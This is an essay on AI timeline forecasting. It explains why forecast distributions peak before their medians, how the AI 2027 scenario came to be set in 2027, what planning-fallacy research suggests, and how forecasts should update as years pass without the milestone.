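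Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. The most likely term is the one that starts in January 2029, although the most likely year is 2028. The current term has a higher probability per year but a lower total because it had less than three years left. A mode depends on how wide the periods are, which is one of its weaknesses as a summary, while the median does not.

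In Lifland's spring 2025 models of when the superhuman coder (SC) will arrive, the most likely year also came before the median. He published both years for each version of the model.

| Model | Most likely year | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 |
| Time horizon, revised May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 |
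| Benchmarks and gaps, revised May 2025 | 2027 and 2028 about equal | March 2030 |

The May corrections moved the medians by 18 and 15 months but the peaks by at most a year. Corrections that make the slow runs slower can move the median a lot while barely changing the peak.

Forecasts from large groups show the same pattern. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's response to the scenario, reproduced the AGI forecasts from Metaculus and from Manifold, a prediction market. In April 2025 both forecasts peaked in 2027 or at the very end of it, and both had a median of 2031. According to a reply quoted in *Comments on AI 2027*, each of the scenario's authors gave the SC at least about a 20% chance of arriving by 2027, roughly the year they considered most likely. The log-normal example suggests about the same chance of arrival by the end of the most likely year.

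### Adding up several steps

The gap is larger when a milestone depends on several steps in a row. Suppose there are five steps, each with a log-normal duration with a median of 6 months and a σ of 0.8. The most likely duration of each step is 6 × exp(−0.64), or about 3.2 months, and these five durations add up to about 16 months.

If the steps are independent, the total behaves quite differently. Its most likely value is near 32 months, its median near 38 and its mean near 41. The chance that all five steps finish within 16 months is only a little over 1%. For the total to be that short, nearly every step has to go well. A planner who picked the most likely duration at every step would have been reasonable each time and would still end up with a schedule that almost never happens. (Psychologists have found in experiments that people underestimate their own projects in a similar way.)

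The mean is the only one of the three averages that can be added up safely. Five means of 8.3 months add up to 41 months, whether or not the steps are independent. The five medians add up to 30 months, which is too early, but by much less than the sum of the modes.

The gaps in Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps model provide a real example. He gave six of the seven gaps log-normal distributions, so their modes and means can be calculated from their medians and 80% intervals. The feedback gap, for instance, had a median of 6 months and an 80% interval from 0.8 to 45 months, which puts σ near 1.6. Its most likely value is about two weeks and its mean is almost 21 months. Across the six gaps, the modes add up to about 4 months of progress at the 2024 pace, the medians to 24.5 and the means to 68.

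Nobody would write a scenario in which AI closes six large gaps in four months because each was most likely to take a few weeks. The literal mode is nearly useless when the range is this wide. Forecasters who call a duration "most likely" probably mean something between the mode and the median, so a scenario built from their guesses should come before the median forecast by less than adding up the modes suggests.

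In October 2025, in a discussion of how well AI 2027's predictions were holding up, a commenter raised this problem with Lifland, who had written that the scenario was close to most of the authors' modes. The commenter took "mode" to mean the result of repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, and pointed out that adding up such conditional modes understates the overall mode when each step has a long right tail. Lifland replied that he had meant only the most likely year for the SC to arrive. He thought the mode was poorly defined for most other choices in the story, since it depends on how one divides up the possibilities and which earlier events one takes as given.

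Both points are sound and do not conflict. The mode of a full distribution already accounts for the chance that any step takes a long time, so 2027 could be the correct mode. The commenter's warning applies to anyone who arrives at a date by repeatedly choosing the most likely next event.

Choosing the most likely event can also make a story too slow. In the AXRP interview, Lifland imagined some dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome for each month would never include it, even though it has a 60% chance of happening at least once in 30 months. Leaving it out makes the story too fast if the event is a war, but too slow if it is a breakthrough in training methods. The systematic bias towards early dates comes from durations, which have a minimum of zero and no maximum, so it doesn't apply to every choice a scenario's writer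 makes.

### How far the steps move together

The result of about 1% depends on the five steps being independent. If they are perfectly correlated, the total is five times the length of one step, so the mode of the total equals the sum of the steps' modes. The table shows the five-step example at three levels of correlation between the logarithms of the durations.

| Correlation | Mode | Median | Mean | Chance of finishing within 16 months |
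|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 months | 38 months | 41 months | about 1% |
| 0.7 | 20 months | 32 months | 41 months | about 15% |
| 1 | 16 months | 30 months | 41 months | 21% |

Correlation matters so much because independent steps partly cancel out. When one goes well, another usually goes badly, so very short and very long totals are both rare. Perfectly correlated steps don't cancel, which widens the 80% interval from roughly 23 to 64 months to about 11 to 84. Someone who thinks the same few causes drive all the steps should therefore give more probability to both very fast and very slow outcomes.

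Lifland and Jurkovic set the correlation between their gaps at 0.7 because they thought that if one ability proved hard to achieve, the others probably would too. They gave no calculation for the number, but it seems a sensible guess for AI research, because the growth of computing power, the amount of money available and the quality of AI companies' researchers affect every technical step at once. The later AI Futures Model goes further by having a single quantity, effective compute, drive all the abilities in it. But in August 2026, Lifland and his fellow modellers wrote that the idea of one number determining capability seemed "increasingly fraught".

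There is also evidence for a lower correlation. Current AI systems are much less well-rounded than people, so progress in one skill is an imperfect guide to progress in another. The correlation probably also depends on how broad the milestone is. The steps to an Automated Coder (AC) all take place inside a few companies and mostly involve software. Transforming the world economy also requires factories, robots, legal changes and customers, which have less in common with one another. Low correlation is therefore less of a problem for a fast scenario that ends with automated coding than for one that continues until AI transforms the economy.

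### When the slowest requirement sets the date

AI companies work on many weaknesses at the same time, and an ability that needs all of them fixed arrives when the last one is fixed. If n independent requirements each have a chance F(t) of being met by time t, the chance that all of them are met by then is F(t)ⁿ.

If the same five steps, each with a median of 6 months, all start at once, the chance that all five finish within 6 months is one in 32, or about 3%. The most likely finishing time is about 11 months, and the median is about 15. That median is much shorter than the 38 months needed in sequence, but it is still two and a half times the median for a single step. If the five were perfectly correlated, the median would be 6 months.

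The AC milestone requires AI to cover the full range of coding work, so an AI that does 95% of the job very well may still need people for the rest. The AI Futures Project's model has a setting that controls whether the last tasks are automated soon after most of the others or much later.

Forecasters name different skills that AI may be last to acquire. Schwarz reports that FutureSearch's leading candidate was communication between AI agents, together with deciding what to work on. Even a narrow assignment, such as making one piece of code run faster, involves many choices of approach, and a team has to coordinate them. Halstead thinks the last obstacle could be how well AI judges what is true and how reliably it does what its users want. He adds that these problems already reduce the measured speed-up from AI, so extrapolating that speed-up partly accounts for them. The extrapolation would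 be too optimistic only if AI's judgment and reliability improve more slowly than its technical skill.

Sometimes a company needs only one of several routes to work, so the date depends on the fastest one. With two independent routes to the same ability, each with a median of 4 years and a σ of 1, the median for the earlier of them is 2.3 years. Critics who list everything that AI still lacks tend to leave this out. More training, a better memory system or a different design might fix a weakness in long tasks, and AI developers can try all three.

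### What could cause long delays

Computing power is the most obvious possible bottleneck. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (2026), Andrew O'Shei, who teaches app development at a Paris university, argues that faster researchers soon have to wait for machines. Engineers with AI tools can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but they still need time on a chip cluster, electricity to power it and clean data to test the result.

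The evidence from Anthropic so far is mixed. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* relates, METR found that staff with access to the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet the company's benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Some of that difference must come from staff overestimating their productivity, but some of it is presumably the waiting that O'Shei describes. METR nevertheless saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That is a meaningful finding from people with unusual access, though Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,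 meaning AI that builds better AI.)

Slower growth in inputs mainly lengthens the late part of a forecast. Suppose that the pace of progress halves after three years. A milestone that needs two years of progress at today's pace is unaffected, but one that needs six years takes nine. Besides slower growth in computing power, the April 2025 models included slower growth in the number of human researchers from about 2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) still expected growth in both to slow. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its forecast has a long right tail for two reasons, this slowdown and the shape of the distribution itself. By August, Halstead expected more investment in computing than the model's inputs reflected, so the slowdown may come later than the group first thought.

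Training data could also run short. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress in training data keeps up with progress in algorithms. Lifland thinks modelling data separately would make his dates slightly later, mostly in areas where AI-generated examples are a poor substitute for real ones.

Events outside AI research could also cause delays. Ord suggests that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its largest source of chips, or a financial bubble may have burst and ruined today's leading companies. Unemployment from AI may have reached double digits, which would make strict regulation far easier to pass. A longer wait gives such events more time to happen, so the milestones most likely to be delayed are those that were already going to be late. For example, an event with a 4% chance each year would have an 8% chance of happening within two years and a 46% chance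 within fifteen.

A deliberate slowdown is a real possibility. Dario Amodei has called for a voluntary global slowdown of frontier AI development. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. The AI Futures Project's current forecasts exclude such slowdowns, but a forecast of when transformative AI will actually arrive has to include them, and this can only lengthen the late side of the distribution.

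### When faster research weakens the asymmetry

The calculations so far assume that the pace of progress stays the same on average. If AI speeds up AI research, the pace rises over time, which shortens long waits much more than short ones.

The running example shows how large the effect can be. If its median of 4 years and σ of 1 describe the amount of work, measured in years at today's pace, and the pace doubles every year, then an amount of work W takes log₂(1 + W ln 2) years.

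| | Constant pace | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median | 4 years | 1.9 years |
| 80% interval | 1.1 to 14.4 years | 0.8 to 3.5 years |
| Chance of arrival by the mode | 16% | 37% |

The mode hardly moves, but the median moves two years earlier, and the gap between them shrinks to about four months. If the pace of work doubles steadily, doubling the amount of work adds less than one year to the wait, so even badly underestimating the work causes only a modest delay. The result does depend on how fast the pace doubles. If it doubles every two years instead, the late end of the interval moves from 3.5 years to 5.2. Mowshowitz also says, without doing the arithmetic, that small changes in how quickly things accelerate can make dramatic differences to the date.

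Stronger acceleration can reverse the asymmetry, as in the faster-than-exponential runs of the April 2025 time-horizon model, where the horizon became infinite after 45 months. If the initial doubling time stays at 4.5 months and AI gives no other help, reaching Lifland's low, middle and high requirements of one month, ten years and 1,200 years takes 28, 37 and 41 months. The median is then nine months after the early end of the range and four months before the late end. The dates cluster just before month 45, and the most likely one is about month 39, two months after the median.

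Feedback from AI research removes the asymmetry from a forecast only if the forecaster is almost certain that the acceleration will continue. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that the pace doubles every year and a 40% chance that it stays constant. The combined distribution peaks at about 1.6 years, has a median of 2.3, and has an 80% interval from 0.9 to about 8 years. The long tail returns because the constant-pace case accounts for nearly all the late dates.

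Halstead made this kind of adjustment by hand in August 2026, for the time between the AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The model leaves out that AI could speed up the design and manufacture of chips, and such a speedup would make very long gaps unlikely. He therefore shortened the late tail by giving the gap in each run a maximum, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also worried about unknown stages of research that have to happen in sequence, so he set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, which removed some of the fastest outcomes.

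The evidence for acceleration became much stronger in November. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that one important quantity, AI's contribution to the pace of progress, was five months ahead of the fast scenario in AI 2027.

When more than half of a distribution falls within one year, that year is both the most likely year and the median year, however long the tail is. The group now expects the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, so its most likely and median years are now the same. For TED-AI, the two may still differ. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, and for anyone below 50%, 2027 can still be the most likely year while the median falls in 2028 or later.

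## How a dated scenario is written, and how AI 2027 got its year

Timeline distributions peak early, so forecasters can set a story in the most likely year and still expect the real events to take longer. AI 2027 ended up in that position unintentionally. It took its year from Kokotajlo's median and kept that year when his median moved later, two months before publication.

### Writing forward from the present

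In August 2021, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Kokotajlo posted an earlier dated scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, which covered AI from 2022 to 2026. He wrote the events of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if those events had happened, and continued this way year by year. He argued that most authors know their ending and arrange events to reach it, which isn't how real history works.

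In his scenario for 2024, AI systems that think in long streams of text keep losing the thread. In 2025, developers get around this by training larger systems through trial and error, and AI learns to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts. In 2026, companies use the same technique to build assistants that do useful work. A reader who doubts the prediction about assistants can go back and find the year of the story's first error.

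Kokotajlo's standard was modest. He wanted a story for which he knew no equally detailed and clearly more plausible alternative. He admitted that he often found his own version implausible, but moved on when he couldn't think of a better one. The method still worked rather well. In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a reader graded 35 of the predictions for 2022 to 2024 and marked 19 totally correct.

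One fault of writing a scenario forward is that choosing the most likely event at each step doesn't always produce the most likely history. Suppose next year has a 60% chance of a boom in AI investment and a 40% chance of a slump. A boom could lead to any of three equally likely outcomes, so each history that begins with a boom has a probability of 20%. A slump leads to one particular outcome 90% of the time, so that history has a probability of 36%. A writer who picks the most likely event each year chooses the boom and ends up with a history little more than half as likely as the most likely one. According to the AI Futures Project, the AI 2027 team also wrote forward, but after reaching an ending they scrapped the draft and started again. That at least let them revisit early choices once they knew where those choices led.

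The 2021 story also ran ahead of its author's forecast. Kokotajlo first posted it under the title *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, and his median for AGI was then about 2029. In his unfinished draft of the next instalment, however, AI takes over in 2027. He explained later that the trends he was extending led there, and that he stopped because he found a takeover difficult to write. So a story that he called his median future was heading for its crisis about two years before his median date. One story is thin evidence, but this is the direction that long, lopsided delays would produce. (It didn't make every event early. AI first beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025.)

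### How the team built AI 2027

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around mid-2024, and Romeo Dean supplied the forecasts of computing power and security. The project took more than a year.

Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors tried to depict what they thought most likely on the most important questions, such as the arrival date, the AI's loyalty and the government's involvement. They made an exception for dramatic events, because a story built only from each month's most likely outcome would never include any. Lifland thinks they probably still included too few. But adding more would give critics more events to attack, and the critics would usually be right that a particular event won't happen.

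The reviewer for MIRI similarly called the story unrealistically smooth. He thinks surprises can delay AI by more than they can speed it up, so a story without them will tend to have AI arrive too early.

The authors also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, 8 to 14 people play for four hours, starting in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence, all include cyberattacks, and a few escalate to a world war. The games must have helped the authors with the politics of late 2027, but they couldn't help with the date, because the superhuman coder already exists when each game begins.

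The team published five research supplements alongside the story. The team worked on the research and the story at the same time, and the supplements played quite different roles.

| Supplement | What it contributed to the story |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The team had a first version in early 2024 and copied its results straight in |
| AI goals | The authors listed hypotheses and used the one they thought likeliest |
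| Security | It supported the theft of the model's weights and helped with the cyberattacks |
| Takeoff (progress after AI automates coding) | It guided the choice and spacing of the milestones |
| Timelines | It served mostly as a check that 2027 was plausible |

The timelines model attracted the most technical criticism, but it had little influence on the choice of year. Kokotajlo has said that the team would have rewritten the story if the model had led them to think 2027 was implausible. That was an easy test to pass, since even the version without built-in acceleration gave a superhuman coder more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of that year. The coding errors that critics found therefore don't explain why the story is set in 2027. The simulations also gave the year less support than readers might have assumed from seeing them published with the story.

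### Why the year stayed at 2027

When drafting began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 and Lifland's was 2038, according to the AI Futures Project's published history of their views. The team used Kokotajlo's date because he led the project and the scenario was supposed to represent his view.

Kokotajlo's reasoning at the time was mostly informal. AI already seemed good at nearly everything except long tasks that require planning and correcting mistakes, and companies had barely begun to train it for those. He thought a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. He also couldn't name a benchmark that would still be unsolved after 2027 if its trend continued. Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence, rather than AGI, may have been 2030. If so, the last chapters were set earlier than his median from the start.

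Kokotajlo's AGI median was still 2027 in January 2025. In February he moved it to 2028, a year later than the scenario's date. His main reason was the benchmarks-and-gaps argument that Lifland and Jurkovic had been developing for the scenario's own timelines supplement.

By then the draft was nearly finished. The team considered moving every event a year later but decided against it, because the work would have taken a long time and they thought a later date wouldn't change the story's implications. Lifland told AXRP that computing figures were fairly easy to adjust, but that changing the arrival date or the speed of the takeoff required a lot of rewriting. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction "and because it would be annoying to change".

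The point about implications is mostly fair, since a race between an American and a Chinese company raises the same problems in 2028 as in 2027. But a year's delay would have put the October crisis in the last weeks of an American presidential campaign, which would surely have changed how the government behaved. The delay would also have greatly affected the scenario's reputation, as its authors soon found out.

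Lifland's median moved the other way during the same months, from 2038 to 2035 in the middle of 2024, to 2032 in December and to 2031 by publication. The gap between the two men's medians shrank from eleven years to three. A compromise would have been 2032 or 2033 at the beginning and 2029 or 2030 at the end. Lifland has since said that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between their views. He hadn't really considered it, because 2027 seemed plausible enough and he preferred one person's judgement to design by committee. Relying on one person's judgement is a good way to get a coherent story, but readers took the date to be the whole team's.

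### Several descriptions of the same story

The authors have described the scenario's place in their forecasts in several ways.

| Description | Where it appears | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| "something like our mode" | The first footnote | The year |
| "best guess" | The foreword | The story as a whole |
| "roughly our median guess" | A box just before the 2027 chapters | How fast AI improves during 2027 |
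| "80th percentile fast scenario" | Alexander's announcement | The overall pace |

The mode and the 80th percentile are consistent. If a story is faster than 80% of the possibilities, events have a 20% chance of moving at least as fast, which matches the authors' minimum of about 20% for a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

Alexander's phrase fits his own view and Lifland's better than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo gave that milestone nearly a 50% chance by the same date, so for him the story was only slightly early. All of these percentages slightly overstate the chance of events keeping up with the whole story, because they are for a superhuman coder by December 2027, whereas the story has one in March and superintelligence by December.

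The median in the third row is for a different quantity, the time AI takes to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at everything. The story allows about a year for this, and the authors thought it could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end, superintelligence would arrive in about 2032 even if the story were right about everything before 2027. The authors therefore combined an early start with a middling pace afterwards, so no single percentile describes the whole story.

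"Best guess" is the description most likely to mislead. The phrase is defensible if it means the authors knew of no likelier story with the same amount of detail. But someone who asks a builder for a best guess at a completion date expects the date by which the work will probably be done. By that standard, 2027 was nobody's best guess at publication. Readers who opened the footnote found a correction, but the foreword had none until November 2025.

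### Whether a warning should carry an early date

Soon after publication, a critic objected to the title on practical grounds. The scenario was meant as a warning, but by its authors' own forecasts, 2027 would probably pass without the event, and the public would then dismiss the warning shortly before people needed it. Lifland, for example, gave a superhuman coder at least about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and had a median of 2030. That left a chance of up to about 30% that it would arrive in the following three years, when the scenario's reputation would be at its worst.

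Lifland replied that 2027 was a fair year to depict, given how much probability he and his co-authors put on it. His general rule is that a scenario may use any date between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of its authors' forecasts, provided they are open about it. But he sympathised with the worry about credibility and thought it plausible that they should have chosen a later date.

Others defended the early date by arguing that if something very dangerous has a one-in-five chance of happening within three years, people should hear about it now, and a story set at the median might leave them thinking they had longer. That is a strong reason to write about 2027, but a much weaker one for putting 2027 in the title without a probability, since a reader can learn about an early danger and its chances in the same sentence. Alexander came close to this in the subtitle of his announcement,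 "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The MIRI reviewer, who expected people to look back on the scenario as too fast, also wished it had predicted that reaction more visibly.

The objection is weaker now than in 2025, at least for some milestones. It assumed that the authors did not expect the event to happen in 2027, but since November 2026 they have expected AI that can replace a company's researchers to arrive in 2027.

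One defender compared the story to a work plan. Suppose an employee expects a project to take six months, but the written steps add up to only four. The extra two months allow for delays, some foreseeable and some not. The six-month figure is more useful to a manager scheduling other work. A colleague who wants to criticise the plan or help with it will learn more from the four-month version, because it lists the steps. In the same way, the 2027 story shows AI development without the delays, and the authors' medians of 2028 and 2031 allow for them.

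The comparison explains well why the early version can be worth publishing. It also shows why that version has to come with a forecast that allows for delays, since an employee who gave the manager only the four-month plan would cause trouble. But it oversimplifies how AI 2027 got its date. Kokotajlo began with a median that already allowed for delays, rather than adding up the steps to get 2027. The story became the version without delays only when he changed his mind.

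A critic in the same discussion asked why 2027 should count as things going roughly as expected when the authors' medians were 2028 and later. The critic is right in the ordinary sense of "as expected", because avoiding all unexpected delays takes unusually good luck.

### Experiments on plans and dates

The MIRI reviewer blamed the step-by-step method for the early date, and compared it to the way builders and programmers underestimate how long their projects will take. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. People expect a task to go quickly even when they know that similar tasks have taken longer.

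The best-known evidence comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), in which 37 psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. They also gave one date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and another assuming everything went as badly as it could.

| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 |
| Realistic prediction | 33.9 |
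| If everything went badly | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished by their realistic date, and on average they took a week longer than their worst-case estimate. In another study, students who thought aloud while making predictions talked mainly about how they would do the work, and seldom about how earlier projects had gone. When the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the present task, the optimism disappeared.

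Asking for probabilities instead of a single date doesn't necessarily help. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* describes a later experiment in which students named the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, and only 45% by their 99% date. If the same bias affected AI forecasters, their medians would be too early as well as their scenarios, even though a median allows for delays.

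*People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) tested a natural remedy, having people imagine what could go wrong, and found in five experiments that it did not change their predictions of when they would finish a task. Some participants described a pessimistic course of events, either alone or together with an optimistic one, before making their prediction. They judged the pessimistic scenario less plausible than the optimistic one and ignored it. Even when the researchers varied how plausible the pessimistic scenarios were, participants gave the more plausible ones no extra weight.

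These results don't apply directly to AI 2027, because the students were predicting their own work and wanted to finish it. AI 2027 predicts the work of companies its writers didn't belong to, and they dreaded the outcome. In the research by Buehler and colleagues, people who predicted how long someone else would take overestimated the time. Participants in the experiments by Newby-Clark and colleagues took pessimistic scenarios into account when the task was another person's. On this evidence, outside forecasters should be less prone to predicting early dates than the students were, and might even predict dates that are too late. The experiments apply more directly to a chief executive who predicts when his own company will reach a goal.

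Outsiders forecast well partly because they ask how long similar projects took, but nobody has built transformative AI before. The nearest substitute is the record of earlier AI forecasts, some of which were too early and others too late. In 2022, Lifland moved his median from 2060 to about 2050 because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

Working as a team could push predicted dates even earlier. In the experiments in *Collaborative planning and prediction*, people predicted when their group would finish a project, first individually and then after discussing it. Both sets of predictions were too early, and those made after discussion were earlier still. Lifland has attributed his move from 2038 to 2035 at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. But Kokotajlo's median moved later while he worked with the same people, so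 the group wasn't simply talking itself into earlier dates.

The direction of planning also affects predicted dates. *Backward planning* reports experiments in which participants worked through the steps of a task either from the beginning or from the finished result. Those who started at the end predicted later completion dates, apparently because they thought more about interruptions and obstacles. Kokotajlo had a good reason to write forward, since a writer who starts from an ending can contrive a route to it. But the experiments suggest that, after writing the story forward, a scenario team could check it by working back from superintelligence and asking at each stage what had to be finished first. This would take little effort.

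A detailed list of the work that remains seems to make people more cautious and their estimates longer, while a smooth account of how the work gets done seems to have the opposite effect. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found in 2004 that people gave longer estimates for jobs such as holiday shopping after listing the parts. Similarly, Kokotajlo moved his median later by a year after considering Lifland and Jurkovic's list of gaps.

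Detail also affects how likely a story seems. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul, and they published the results the next year in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would completely suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes it. Yet the average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

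The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to believe. The participants were professionals, so expertise evidently offers little protection. The stolen weights and the leaked memo in AI 2027 may have a similar effect, making superintelligence in December 2027 more credible to readers at the end of the story than it would be as a bare date. The same error can favor late dates, since an equally vivid story about a long AI winter would make 2060 feel more likely. AI 2027 also had some protection that the forecasters in Istanbul lacked, because it separately estimated the chance of a superhuman coder by each date, without reference to the plot.

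### Publishing several scenarios instead

If one vivid story makes its date seem too likely, an obvious answer is to publish several, as corporate planners have done for decades. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's team at the oil company Shell wrote a small set of scenarios, including one with a sharp rise in the price of oil, to make managers consider futures they were ignoring. Planners in this tradition usually give no probabilities, because they want to know whether a decision would work in every scenario and worry that managers would prepare only for the most likely one.

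Climate research shows that this approach can lead readers to mistake an extreme scenario for a forecast, even when milder ones accompany it. The scenarios the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses also come without probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider warned in 2001 that readers would supply their own, and many did. For years, researchers and journalists treated a very high emissions pathway called RCP8.5 as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out in *Nature* in 2020 that its designers had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future.

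The most systematic set of scenarios for AI is in *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The five scenarios, called the Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and several have more than one ending. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the outside experts who gave feedback.

The Centre for Future Generations cut a list of 25 factors to nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether America's lead over China is less than a year. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use, grouped the rest into about ten types, and then wrote each story year by year. This method guards well against a writer's habit of following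 one favourite path, because the unusual combinations are listed before anyone starts writing.

However, the number of scenarios in such a set isn't evidence about likelihood. The team dropped the combination in which powerful open models exist and nobody seriously misuses them because misuse was more relevant to policy, not because they considered the combination unlikely. They also decided against giving each scenario a probability, so that policymakers would think about all of them. A minister can use the set to test whether a law would work in both a plateau and a takeoff, but not to decide how much to spend on preparing for the takeoff, which depends on whether its chance is nearer 5% or 50%. The OECD's 2026 scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 have the same limitation. They describe progress that stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and the OECD treats all four as plausible.

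The Forecasting Research Institute has combined scenarios with probabilities. In 2025 it gave a panel of experts three descriptions of AI in 2030 and asked which one reality would most closely resemble. On average the experts gave 23% to rapid progress, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks, and 28% to slow progress, in which it remains a useful assistant. They gave the remaining half or so to moderate progress. These forecasts predate most of AI's progress in 2026, so the probability for the rapid scenario is probably too low. Asking which scenario will be closest is still sensible, because a detailed scenario has almost no chance of coming true exactly.

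AI 2027 has two endings, and Lifland has said that one reason for the second was to keep readers from thinking the team was sure of the first. The second ending shows uncertainty about the outcome but not about the date, because both endings share a single history until the autumn of 2027. The team hoped other people would write more varied scenarios, and offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative. A second full story set in the 2030s would have shown the team's uncertainty about timing most clearly, but writing it would have taken far more work than the one-year delay they had already decided against.

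The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, avoids part of the problem because it recommends a policy. Alexander called it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If there were no superintelligence in 2039, that wouldn't count against the group's judgement of the technology. But *AI 2040* still includes a forecast that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted. That date was close to the median Kokotajlo had given earlier in 2026 for AI at the level of top human experts. The group published the scenario in July 2026, four months before its forecasts moved sharply earlier.

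## How forecasts move as time passes and evidence arrives

The forecasters who moved their dates sharply earlier in November 2026 had spent most of 2025 moving them later. A date that keeps slipping is sometimes an admission of error, but a forecast also moves when forecasters learn only that another year has passed without the event. It helps to work out the size of that movement before asking what the rest of a revision shows.

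### Updating after quiet years

When a year passes without the milestone, the forecaster removes that year from the distribution and scales up the remaining probabilities until they total 100%. In the log-normal example with a median wait of 4 years and σ = 1, the milestone has a 24% chance of arriving in the first two years. If it doesn't, 76% of the original probability remains, and half of that is 38%. The new median is therefore the time by which the original forecast gave a 24% + 38% = 62% chance of arrival, about 5.5 years from the start. A forecaster whose median at the end of 2026 was the end of 2030 should move it to the middle of 2032 if the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2028.

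| Quiet years so far | Median, counted from the start | Median wait still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 1 | 4.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 5.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 7.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 8 | 12.8 years | 4.8 years |

The median date gets later in every row, but the remaining wait first shrinks and then grows. It shrinks during the first year because this forecaster never thought a very short wait was likely, so ruling one out changes the forecast little. If the problem is still unsolved after eight years, the forecaster expects a longer wait than at the beginning, because the problem is probably one of the hard ones.

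In a simpler case, a milestone has the same chance of arriving every year. If that chance is 16%, the median wait is four years, and it is still four years after a decade in which the milestone hasn't arrived. Few people think AI research works like this, since progress accumulates, but the case shows that a forecast date can move a full year later every year without anyone having made a mistake.

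The same arithmetic applies to the shares by presidential term that Ord, writing for Forethought, reads from Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for top-expert-level AI.

| American presidential term | Original share | After one quiet term | After two quiet terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | – | – |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | – |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 18% | 35% |
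| Later | 24% | 33% | 65% |

Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2030. After one quiet term, the next term has 49%, just short of half, so the median falls a little after January 2033. Less than three years of waiting would have pushed the date back by more than two. (Kokotajlo has since moved much earlier, so these are no longer his numbers.)

Years that pass without the milestone should also lower a forecaster's confidence in theories of AI progress that predicted an early arrival. Suppose, as before, that someone gives a 60% chance that the pace of progress doubles every year and a 40% chance that it stays constant. The milestone had a 53% chance of arriving within two years if the pace doubles, and a 24% chance if it stays constant. Two years without it should lower the forecaster's confidence in the doubling from 60% to 48%, and a third should lower it to 30%.

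### When a slipping date is a bad sign

In the log-normal example, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 starts at 50%. At the end of 2028, that chance will be 100% if the milestone has arrived and 34% if it hasn't. The forecaster gives arrival by then a 24% chance, and 0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 34% is about 50%. For any consistent forecaster, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who is sure that next year's evidence will lower the figure to 34% should say 34% now.

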